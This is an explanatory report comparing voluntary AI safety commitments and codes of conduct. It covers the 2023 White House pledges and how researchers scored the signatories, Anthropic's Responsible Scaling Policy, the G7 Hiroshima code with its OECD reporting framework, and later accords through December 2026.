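# Voluntary AI safety commitments and codes of conduct compared across companies and countries

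## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and how to compare them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise, usually by a company that builds AI systems, about how it will test, secure, disclose or oversee them. No law requires the company to make the promise, and no regulator can directly enforce it. Lawyers call such texts soft law, a term for standards that are intended to shape conduct but have no legal force. Governments, industry bodies and companies have produced many of them since July 2023, when seven American firms agreed to eight commitments at the White House.

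*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, describes self-regulation as a system in which participants set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure. This description fits much of the field, but governments drafted several of the texts, and the EU's code is attached to a statute.

### Four kinds of document

In a pledge, companies sign a common list of promises, often at a government's invitation. For example, the first signatories of the White House commitments of July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

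A code of conduct is a written list of expected practices that organisations can adopt with or without signing anything. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued one in October 2023 with 11 commitments in areas such as risk management and transparency reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that companies have not signed it as they did some national texts, which makes it harder to say whom it covers.

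A company can also publish its own policy, generally called a safety framework, on how it will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do at set levels of risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with a safety framework.

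The last kind of commitment is a declaration signed by states. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. In the Australian Government's copy, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they affirm their dedication to international cooperation on AI. No company signed the declaration, but sixteen companies agreed to a separate pledge at the same summit, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so "Seoul" on its own can mean either. The kinds of commitment also overlap in practice, since the companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks.

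### The vocabulary of the promises

Most of these documents concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, but each document defines the threshold differently. In July 2023, seven companies made model-specific promises only about models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applied these promises to any model more powerful than the best one the same company had so far produced. A company well behind the leaders might never have built a model that met the July test, but its next flagship would qualify under the September wording.

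AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A model that only matches the most advanced ones is therefore covered by the Seoul pledge but not by the July 2023 wording.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, so their theft is a separate security problem. The 2023 signatories promised to give access only to staff whose jobs require it and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. This promise covers only unreleased weights. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so those weights no longer need protection from theft.

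Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The White House list of risks to look for included cyberattacks, control of physical systems, bias, a model's ability to copy itself, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. In external red-teaming, independent experts do the testing.

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a company says it must add safeguards or stop. Some thresholds come with a halt clause, a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the threshold. Anthropic's early policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company should introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. Thresholds are less clear in practice than on paper. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the biology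 tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results.

An external audit is a check by an outside body of whether a company does what it said it would. It differs from external red-teaming, in which outsiders probe the model. Some of the 2023 White House commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023). On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general), according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House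 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as their deadline for hiring external auditors.

### Why governments asked and companies agreed

The US government chose voluntary commitments in 2023 partly because it had few other options. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, told Axios in *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the government would need legislation to gain regulatory authority over the industry and to make the promised actions last. He also wanted to move quickly, because he had learned from social media that officials "cannot chase this technology". A month earlier, Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) had attributed the voluntary approach partly to concern that the regulatory process would be too slow.

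Officials presented the pledges as a stopgap. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called them a promising step and said that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action, with an executive order on the way. Biden issued the order, and his successor's administration rescinded it, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

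In Britain the stated reason was uncertainty. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (Oxford Sparks, 2023) quotes Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who objected the same day that this ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. Sunak's argument is reasonable against detailed technical rules, but weaker against a basic duty to test models and report the results, because a legislature can write that duty without knowing what the tests will find. Sunak also said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that a new state body, the AI Safety Institute, would examine models too.

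Companies' motives are harder to document, since firms rarely announce that they signed something to keep legislators away. The best-documented motive is reputation. Nash, writing on the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry is the standard example. AI developers, who themselves warn about the dangers of what they build, have a similar problem. Another motive is attracting customers. The White House signatories accepted a text that justifies robust red-teaming on commercial as much as moral grounds, describing it as essential for building successful products and for public confidence.

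Anthropic has openly said it hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that such policies would become industry standards or inform later laws. It also wanted the policy to be a "forcing function" inside the company, so that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model.

Companies may also make voluntary commitments to avoid regulation, since acting early may persuade lawmakers that a statute is unnecessary, or at least lead to a milder one. Events since the 2026 accord are consistent with this motive but don't prove it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interpreted the signing as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Companies do not always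 oppose regulation. On the day of the 2023 pledge, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models. Some experts and smaller competitors suspected that the kind of rules under discussion would benefit large firms most, because only they could afford to comply.

### The main objection, and the reply

Critics say that companies keep voluntary promises only when doing so is easy. Research on treaties contains an older and more rigorous version of this criticism. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with their international agreements even though violations are rarely punished, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people thought. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts the observation but rejects the conclusion, arguing that states often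 choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. It compares them to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes, more likely because it has switched to easier pieces than because rehearsals are useless.

On this view, the important measure of an agreement is its depth, meaning how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues worked through a case in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and either can gain in the short run by cheating on a deal to lower them. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so each state must threaten a longer return to high tariffs to make cheating a net loss for the other. A 5 percent cut requires a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat of permanent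 punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

Unlike states, companies that sign an AI pledge cannot retaliate with tariffs, which if anything makes deep promises harder to sustain. Some of the evidence fits this. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* reported that the 2023 package partly formalised what the major firms were already doing. The package required them to report risks such as bias, but not to eliminate them. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry's own Responsible Care programme, concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

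Anthropic's early policy implied that it would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional, and that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Still, the dropped commitment was probably among the hardest in the policy to honour.

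One argument for voluntary commitments is that they let companies and governments try practices out before anyone makes them law. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, grant that voluntary measures let companies pilot different approaches. Anthropic says that its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, in force since May 2025, proved feasible at reasonable cost. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The charge that companies do only what is cheap can also be overstated. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading developers with investing more in safety than any law required, although it rates the accountability of their commitments as failing because they don't have to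 justify their safety decisions before any forum.

The reply seems right about disclosure. Legislators mainly adopted the duty to write and publish a framework, which leading firms had already shown they could meet. The reply is less convincing about more demanding promises. If companies try only easy measures, lawmakers learn only that those measures work, and a statute modelled on existing practice will require no more than companies were already doing.

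### Six questions to ask of each document

Texts this different need a common set of questions.

1. Who wrote it? A company that drafts its own policy can pick promises it already keeps. A government can ask for more, but it needs companies to agree. Occasionally the author is neither: the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported in December 2026.

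2. Who signed? Absences matter, and so does whether the promise suits the signatory. The White House asked for security around model weights from some firms that largely do not develop models.

3. Which systems does it cover? Besides the definition of the frontier, it is worth checking whether a promise begins only at public release. The 2023 signatories promised red-teaming for major public releases, which leaves out a model that a company uses only in-house.

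4. What does it promise? To "work toward" information sharing or "invest in" cybersecurity, both phrases from 2023, is to promise effort, and a company can hardly fail at that. Outsiders can verify more easily whether it has published a report. Keeping a model's risks below a threshold is a promise about results, and much the most demanding.

5. Who checks? It may be the company, an auditor it pays, a government institute or nobody. At Seoul, companies undertook to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their frameworks. A company could satisfy that wording by explaining that they do not.

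6. What follows a breach? Usually bad publicity and no formal penalty. Michigan Public (2023) reported on the day of the first pledge that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold companies to account, although Zients promised to use every lever the government had. It also matters whether a company can avoid a breach by rewriting the promise first, as it can with a policy of its own.

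### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: seven US companies make the White House commitments.
- 12 September 2023: eight more companies join them; Apple follows in July 2024.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- September 2023: Canada issues a voluntary code for advanced generative AI.
- October 2023: the G7 issues the Hiroshima code of conduct.
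- November 2023: states sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- April 2024: Japan issues its AI Guidelines for Business.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and state leaders to the Seoul Declaration.
- 22 May 2024: companies adopt the Seoul AI Business Pledge in South Korea.
- May 2024: Singapore issues its governance framework for generative AI.
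- September 2024: Australia publishes its Voluntary AI Safety Standard.
- December 2024: Chinese companies sign the AI Safety Commitments of an industry alliance.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- November 2025: India publishes its AI Governance Guidelines.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic releases version 3.0 of its policy, without the pause promise.
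- 29 September 2026: six US companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- December 2026: AI developers sign the Dumfries House Principles, and the accord's first deadline, for hiring auditors, falls on the 31st.

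## The White House commitments of 2023

The pledge that seven AI companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023 is about three pages long. According to the White House, the Biden administration consulted 20 other governments while developing it, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK but not China. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's briefing, described the commitments as providing some accountability while binding rules went through the legislative process. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but insisted that binding regulation had to follow.

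### The eight commitments

The White House text arranges the promises under safety, security and trust.

Two of the commitments concern safety. Companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts red-team their models, and to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures. They also promised to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments, for example about dangerous capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards. To do this, each company would set up or join a forum where firms could develop common standards.

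Two more commitments concern security. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access, running a programme to detect insider threats and keeping the weights in a secure environment. They also promised to reward outsiders who find weaknesses in their AI systems, either through a new bounty, contest or prize, or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty, which pays people for reporting software flaws.

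The most technical of the four commitments on trust is a promise to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images through watermarks (signals hidden in a file) or provenance data (a record of where the file came from). The watermark or data should identify the service or model, but need not identify the user. Companies also promised tools for checking whether a file came from their system. The commitment does not cover AI-generated text, or audio and images that are easy to tell from real ones.

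Companies also promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The last two commitments are to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Outsiders can usually find out whether a bug bounty covers a company's AI systems. But companies only "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, and it is hard to see what would count as a breach.

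### Three rounds of signatories

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This second group was more varied, as Nvidia mainly sells chips, Salesforce and Palantir sell software to businesses and governments, and Scale AI tests models for other developers. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) presented Apple's signature as further proof that the commitments were "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

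The September signatories agreed to a slightly softer text. The White House added a sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teaming now had to be consistent with privacy law and companies' contracts. Companies had to consider the listed risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These changes make sense for firms that build tools for business customers, but they also made it easier for each company to decide that a particular test was unnecessary.

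### The scope clause

The July text greatly limits what the companies promised by applying commitments that mention particular models only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This restriction covers the specific duties in five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reporting. The other three, on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges, have no such limit.

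The companies therefore promised almost nothing specific about the models already in use when they signed. The clause excluded GPT-4 itself. Because the test was overall power, it also excluded any specialised model that surpassed the others in only one field, such as biology, even if that model could be dangerous in that field.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, the clause would soon have covered most new models from the leading companies as models improved. If it refers to the frontier at the time of each release, the clause would cover only models that surpassed all existing ones, and a company releasing the second-best model would not have to red-team it. The list of named models favours the first reading, but the text is not explicit.

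The September wording compared a new model with the signatory's own best one. It still left out models already on the market and any smaller models released alongside a company's flagship, even if many more people used them. When Apple signed, the White House did not specify which of the two wordings Apple had accepted.

### How researchers scored the signatories

The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, so outsiders checked on the companies' progress. On the first anniversary, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a summary of the resulting article, reports more red-teaming and watermarking but finds it unclear what difference the commitments had made. As part of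 a review of all the signatories, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, e-mailed Amazon's press office in December 2024 to ask for a statement on the company's progress.

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each drawn from a passage in the White House text. The commitment on bounties has two indicators, and the one on public reporting has seven. The commitments do not specify how much action is enough, so the researchers wrote a criterion for each indicator. For example, a company got the point for protecting children if it worked with specialist organisations against child sexual abuse material.

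The researchers counted only a company's own public material as evidence, including research papers, model documentation, blog posts and safety frameworks. They excluded leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. They searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service. For indicators about a specific model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

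Two members of the research team independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363 (75.6 percent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which suggests that the companies could not have known exactly what they had promised either.

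A company's percentage is the number of indicators it meets divided by 30. OpenAI met 25, so it scored 83.3 percent. Because every indicator has the same weight, public reporting makes up almost a quarter of the total and bounties only a fifteenth. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, the average across companies would fall from 53 to 49 percent.

### A worked example: OpenAI and model weights

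The commitment on model weights has three indicators. The longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives the criteria and evidence for each.

- Security controls: the company must describe controls that protect the weights specifically, so general good practice in cloud security does not count. OpenAI had described secure research environments that protect model weights, and it got the point.
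- Insider threats: the company must have a programme for detecting them that covers its models or AI services. The researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI, and it got no point.
- Access: the company must restrict access to the weights to staff who need it. OpenAI had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources including model weights. It got the point.

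That gives OpenAI two out of three points (66.7 percent) for this commitment, which count toward the 25 points it earned overall.

Anthropic also got two points, but for security controls and insider threats. It got no point for access because its published policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to weights. Anthropic is unlikely to let all its staff copy its models, so the missing point probably reflects the policy's wording more than a gap in security.

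### Results

On average, companies met slightly more than half of the indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 percent in the abstract on the journal's website and 53.3 percent in the article's results section. The higher figure matches their table of individual scores, which adds up to 256 of a possible 480 points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

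The averages for each commitment vary much more:

| Heading | Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safety | Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Safety | Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security | Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Security | Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Trust | Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Trust | Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
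| Trust | Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Trust | Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The two figures for model weights differ because only one includes points given to Palantir by default. In their detailed table, the researchers gave Palantir all three points because it did not appear to develop frontier models. With those points, the average is 22.9 percent, the figure in the article's results section. Without them, it is 16.7 percent, which rounds to the 17 percent in the abstract, and 11 of the 16 companies score zero. Scale AI also generally did not build models, so the researchers scored it on a product, Donovan, but they gave it no default points.

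Default points also explain much of the high score for marking AI-generated content. Half of the signatories received full marks because they did not make audio or image models. Among the eight that did, the average was still about 84 percent, higher than for any other commitment. Many of these companies had adopted the same industry standard for provenance data, and six sat on the steering committee of the coalition that developed it.

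Companies did best where a promise suited their commercial interests. For example, all 16 published descriptions of what their models could do. But only OpenAI and Anthropic described red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House list. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

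The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September signatories 44.6 percent. The July group had seven more weeks to publish documents, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely scored higher because its business practices were closer to the commitments. Inflection's result fits this view, since it signed in July but scored only 36.7 percent. The other six July signatories all scored at least 66 percent and were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The gap between the rounds therefore mostly reflects the difference between these six developers and the rest.

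Forum membership also gave companies some points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. However, two points out of 30 can explain only a small part of the gap of about 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

### How much the scores can show

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may have broken it, or kept it without telling anyone. Silence about model weights can be sensible, because details of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so firms can evidently disclose something without giving much away. The 17 percent average is therefore weak evidence of how well companies protected their weights in 2024, and better evidence of how little the public could find out.

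A point does not prove that a company kept its commitment, either. Wang and colleagues relied on OpenAI's description of its research environments, which nobody inspected. They also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships against abuse material, although, as they point out, its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which keeps anyone from detecting such abuse there. They rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as progress on its commitments but got no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its own AI systems.

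The scores are most informative for commitments in which companies promised to publish information. Wang and colleagues write that only the public reporting commitment includes such a promise, but the red-teaming commitment also includes a promise to disclose procedures. A company that published nothing on these subjects about a model covered by the commitments broke its promise. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations covering severe risks for their flagship models.

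Even here, the scope clause makes it hard to identify a breach. Microsoft was one of the companies without such evaluations, and its flagship in the study was Phi-4, a fairly small model. Phi-4 was not obviously more powerful overall than GPT-4, so Microsoft's commitment to publish reports may not have covered it.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The researchers counted actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. They recommend that future signatories report after six months on their actions on each promise, partly to make changes in behavior visible. They also recommend tailoring promises to each company's business. The White House partly did this in a 2024 pledge on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.

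### After January 2025

The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded after taking office in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an entry in an online policy tracker, lists them as adopted and shows no event after September 2023.

No one was monitoring the companies, so they could easily stop mentioning their promises. In early 2025 Anthropic removed several of them from its website, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the deleted material included pledges to share information about managing risks and to research bias. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour its commitments, according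 to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

In August 2025, Anthropic published an overview of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments in general (Anthropic, 2025). Wang and colleagues present Anthropic's public tracking as an example for other companies because it matches each commitment with the actions the company says it has taken. When a company deletes a promise from its website, it is harder for outsiders to know whether the company still considers itself bound, although the deletion does not withdraw the promise.

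Some of the 2023 promises now overlap with law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the framework as covering the assessment of severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the protection of model weights, but does not mention watermarking or research on bias in that description. The companies meant their promises to last only until equivalent regulation was in force, but the 2023 text does not specify whether a state law is enough to end them or whether they can lapse one at a time.

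## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting system

The G7 code of conduct is written for AI developers anywhere in the world, who decide for themselves whether to follow it, whereas the White House asked individual companies to sign its commitments. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to begin talks on generative AI, covering subjects such as copyright, transparency and disinformation. These talks became the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The resulting code came out on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish reports on how they apply the code by answering a common set of questions.

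### The principles and the code

The process produced two main documents. The guiding principles are for all AI actors, meaning anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct is for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, and turns the principles into more detailed actions. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the code refers to an earlier set of principles that also addressed only developers. G7 ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December 2023, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

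The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has 11 actions, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Purpose | Actions | What the G7 asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | 1, 2, 5 | Test systems and reduce their risks throughout development; watch for incidents and misuse after release; adopt and disclose risk management policies |
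| Sharing information | 3, 4 | Publish a report on each significant release; share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers |
| Protecting systems, users and data | 6, 7, 11 | Secure model weights and other assets; help people identify AI-generated content; safeguard personal data and intellectual property |
| Wider benefits | 8, 9, 10 | Prioritise safety research; work on problems such as climate change and health; help develop technical standards |

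Much of this is close to the White House text of three months earlier, including the provision that provenance data need not identify the user. But the G7 code also covers copyright, technical standards and published risk management policies, and it does not exempt AI-generated text from the action on identifying AI content. Its list of risks to test for also includes an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community.

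The code has no list of existing models and no test of relative power, so it avoids the problem with the White House commitments, which left out nearly every model already on the market. But a company cannot tell from the text whether its own model is advanced enough to be covered.

The wording is often softer than the headings suggest. Action 11, for example, has a firm heading about protecting personal data and intellectual property, but the text beneath it only encourages developers to adopt safeguards. Elsewhere, the text has organisations "commit" to things, although no company signed the code. The closest provision to a halt clause tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 did not define "substantial" or specify who should decide. Like the White House, it presented its code as guidance to follow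 while governments worked on more lasting rules.

### How the reporting framework works

The G7 also promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it. It gave this job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, according to the British government's copy of the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). It launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

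The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections:

| Section | Questions |
|---|---:|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 |
| Organisational governance, incidents and transparency | 8 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 |
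| Research and investment in safety | 4 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 |

All but one of the questions were open-ended. The exception was a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Some questions had several parts. The one on information security had five, including how the organisation protects unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats.

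The OECD publishes the answers in full under the reporting organisation's name, but "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Organisations that report can appear under a Hiroshima Process brand, which the OECD says neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code. The only assurance of accuracy in the first questionnaire was a box in which the organisation confirmed that its answers were truthful.

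A report records what an organisation was willing to state in public, which is weak evidence of what it does. It is still useful because a company is easier to challenge once it has described a practice in writing.

### One question, two answers

The first question was how an organisation defines or classifies the risks of AI, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and OpenAI both answered it on 15 April 2025, the deadline for the first round, and their reports were published online.

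Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers one question with a single sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of its other answers take the same form, but some are direct. On staff training, for example, Anthropic says it teaches all new employees about its Responsible Scaling Policy.

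OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two systems for classifying risk. Under the first, a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. The second sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those OpenAI accepts, those it must reduce and those it will not tolerate. The report also lists eight areas of concern, including misuse, privacy, bias and help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

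OpenAI's answer is much more useful to someone who reads only the report. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it distinguishes tolerable risks from intolerable ones, which is what the phrase "unreasonable risks" in the question was meant to elicit.

Anthropic's approach has a different weakness, because the company can change the linked page at any time and has done so. The page now describes Anthropic's compliance framework for California's SB 53, which the company published eight months after filing the report. A reader who follows the link today will not find the answer Anthropic gave in April 2025. But the page may well be more detailed and more current than anything in OpenAI's report, so the short answer does not show that Anthropic disclosed less overall.

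### Who reported in the first cycle

The OECD published the first 19 reports around the start of May 2025, and the total reached 24 by late November. In their Brookings Institution study *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted nine Japanese reports and seven American ones. Canada and Germany had two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. The Indian company Infosys added a 25th on 29 December. France, Italy and the United Kingdom are G7 members, but no organisation listed under them took part.

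Eighteen of the 24 reporting organisations had at least 250 employees. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese telecoms companies such as NTT and KDDI. Three organisations had fewer than ten staff, and a preparatory school in South Korea also submitted a report. The school and the three small organisations are very different from the code's intended audience of organisations developing the most advanced AI.

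According to Bogen and colleagues, the shortest report was 9 pages, from Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German advisory firm, and the longest was 60 pages, from Microsoft. Anthropic's was 10 pages and OpenAI's was 30. Length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

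Participation was also limited to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The G7 has recruited a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region that support the Hiroshima process. But according to Bogen and colleagues, the rules shut out organisations from 13 of these countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates (though the position of three EU members among the 13 is unclear).

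### What the reports revealed

Three groups of researchers studied the first reporting cycle. The OECD analysed the organisations' reports, a team in Japan interviewed people who had written them, and a Brookings team also sought outsiders' views.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers the 20 organisations that had reported by then. According to a summary by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, it found that larger developers tend to have more advanced ways of assessing society-wide risks, while smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and share information directly in contracts with clients. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that many organisations cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which suggests that binding law may shape what companies write in voluntary reports.

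*Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD analysis, examined the first 19 reports. All the participants described several layers of protection, such as technical safeguards combined with monitoring. Their practices on training data were less consistent, and only a few large technology companies had made much progress on watermarks or similar tools. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to share such information privately. The OECD did not check the answers, so these findings describe what organisations claim. The reported gaps are probably more reliable than the reported achievements, since a company has little reason to understate its own work.

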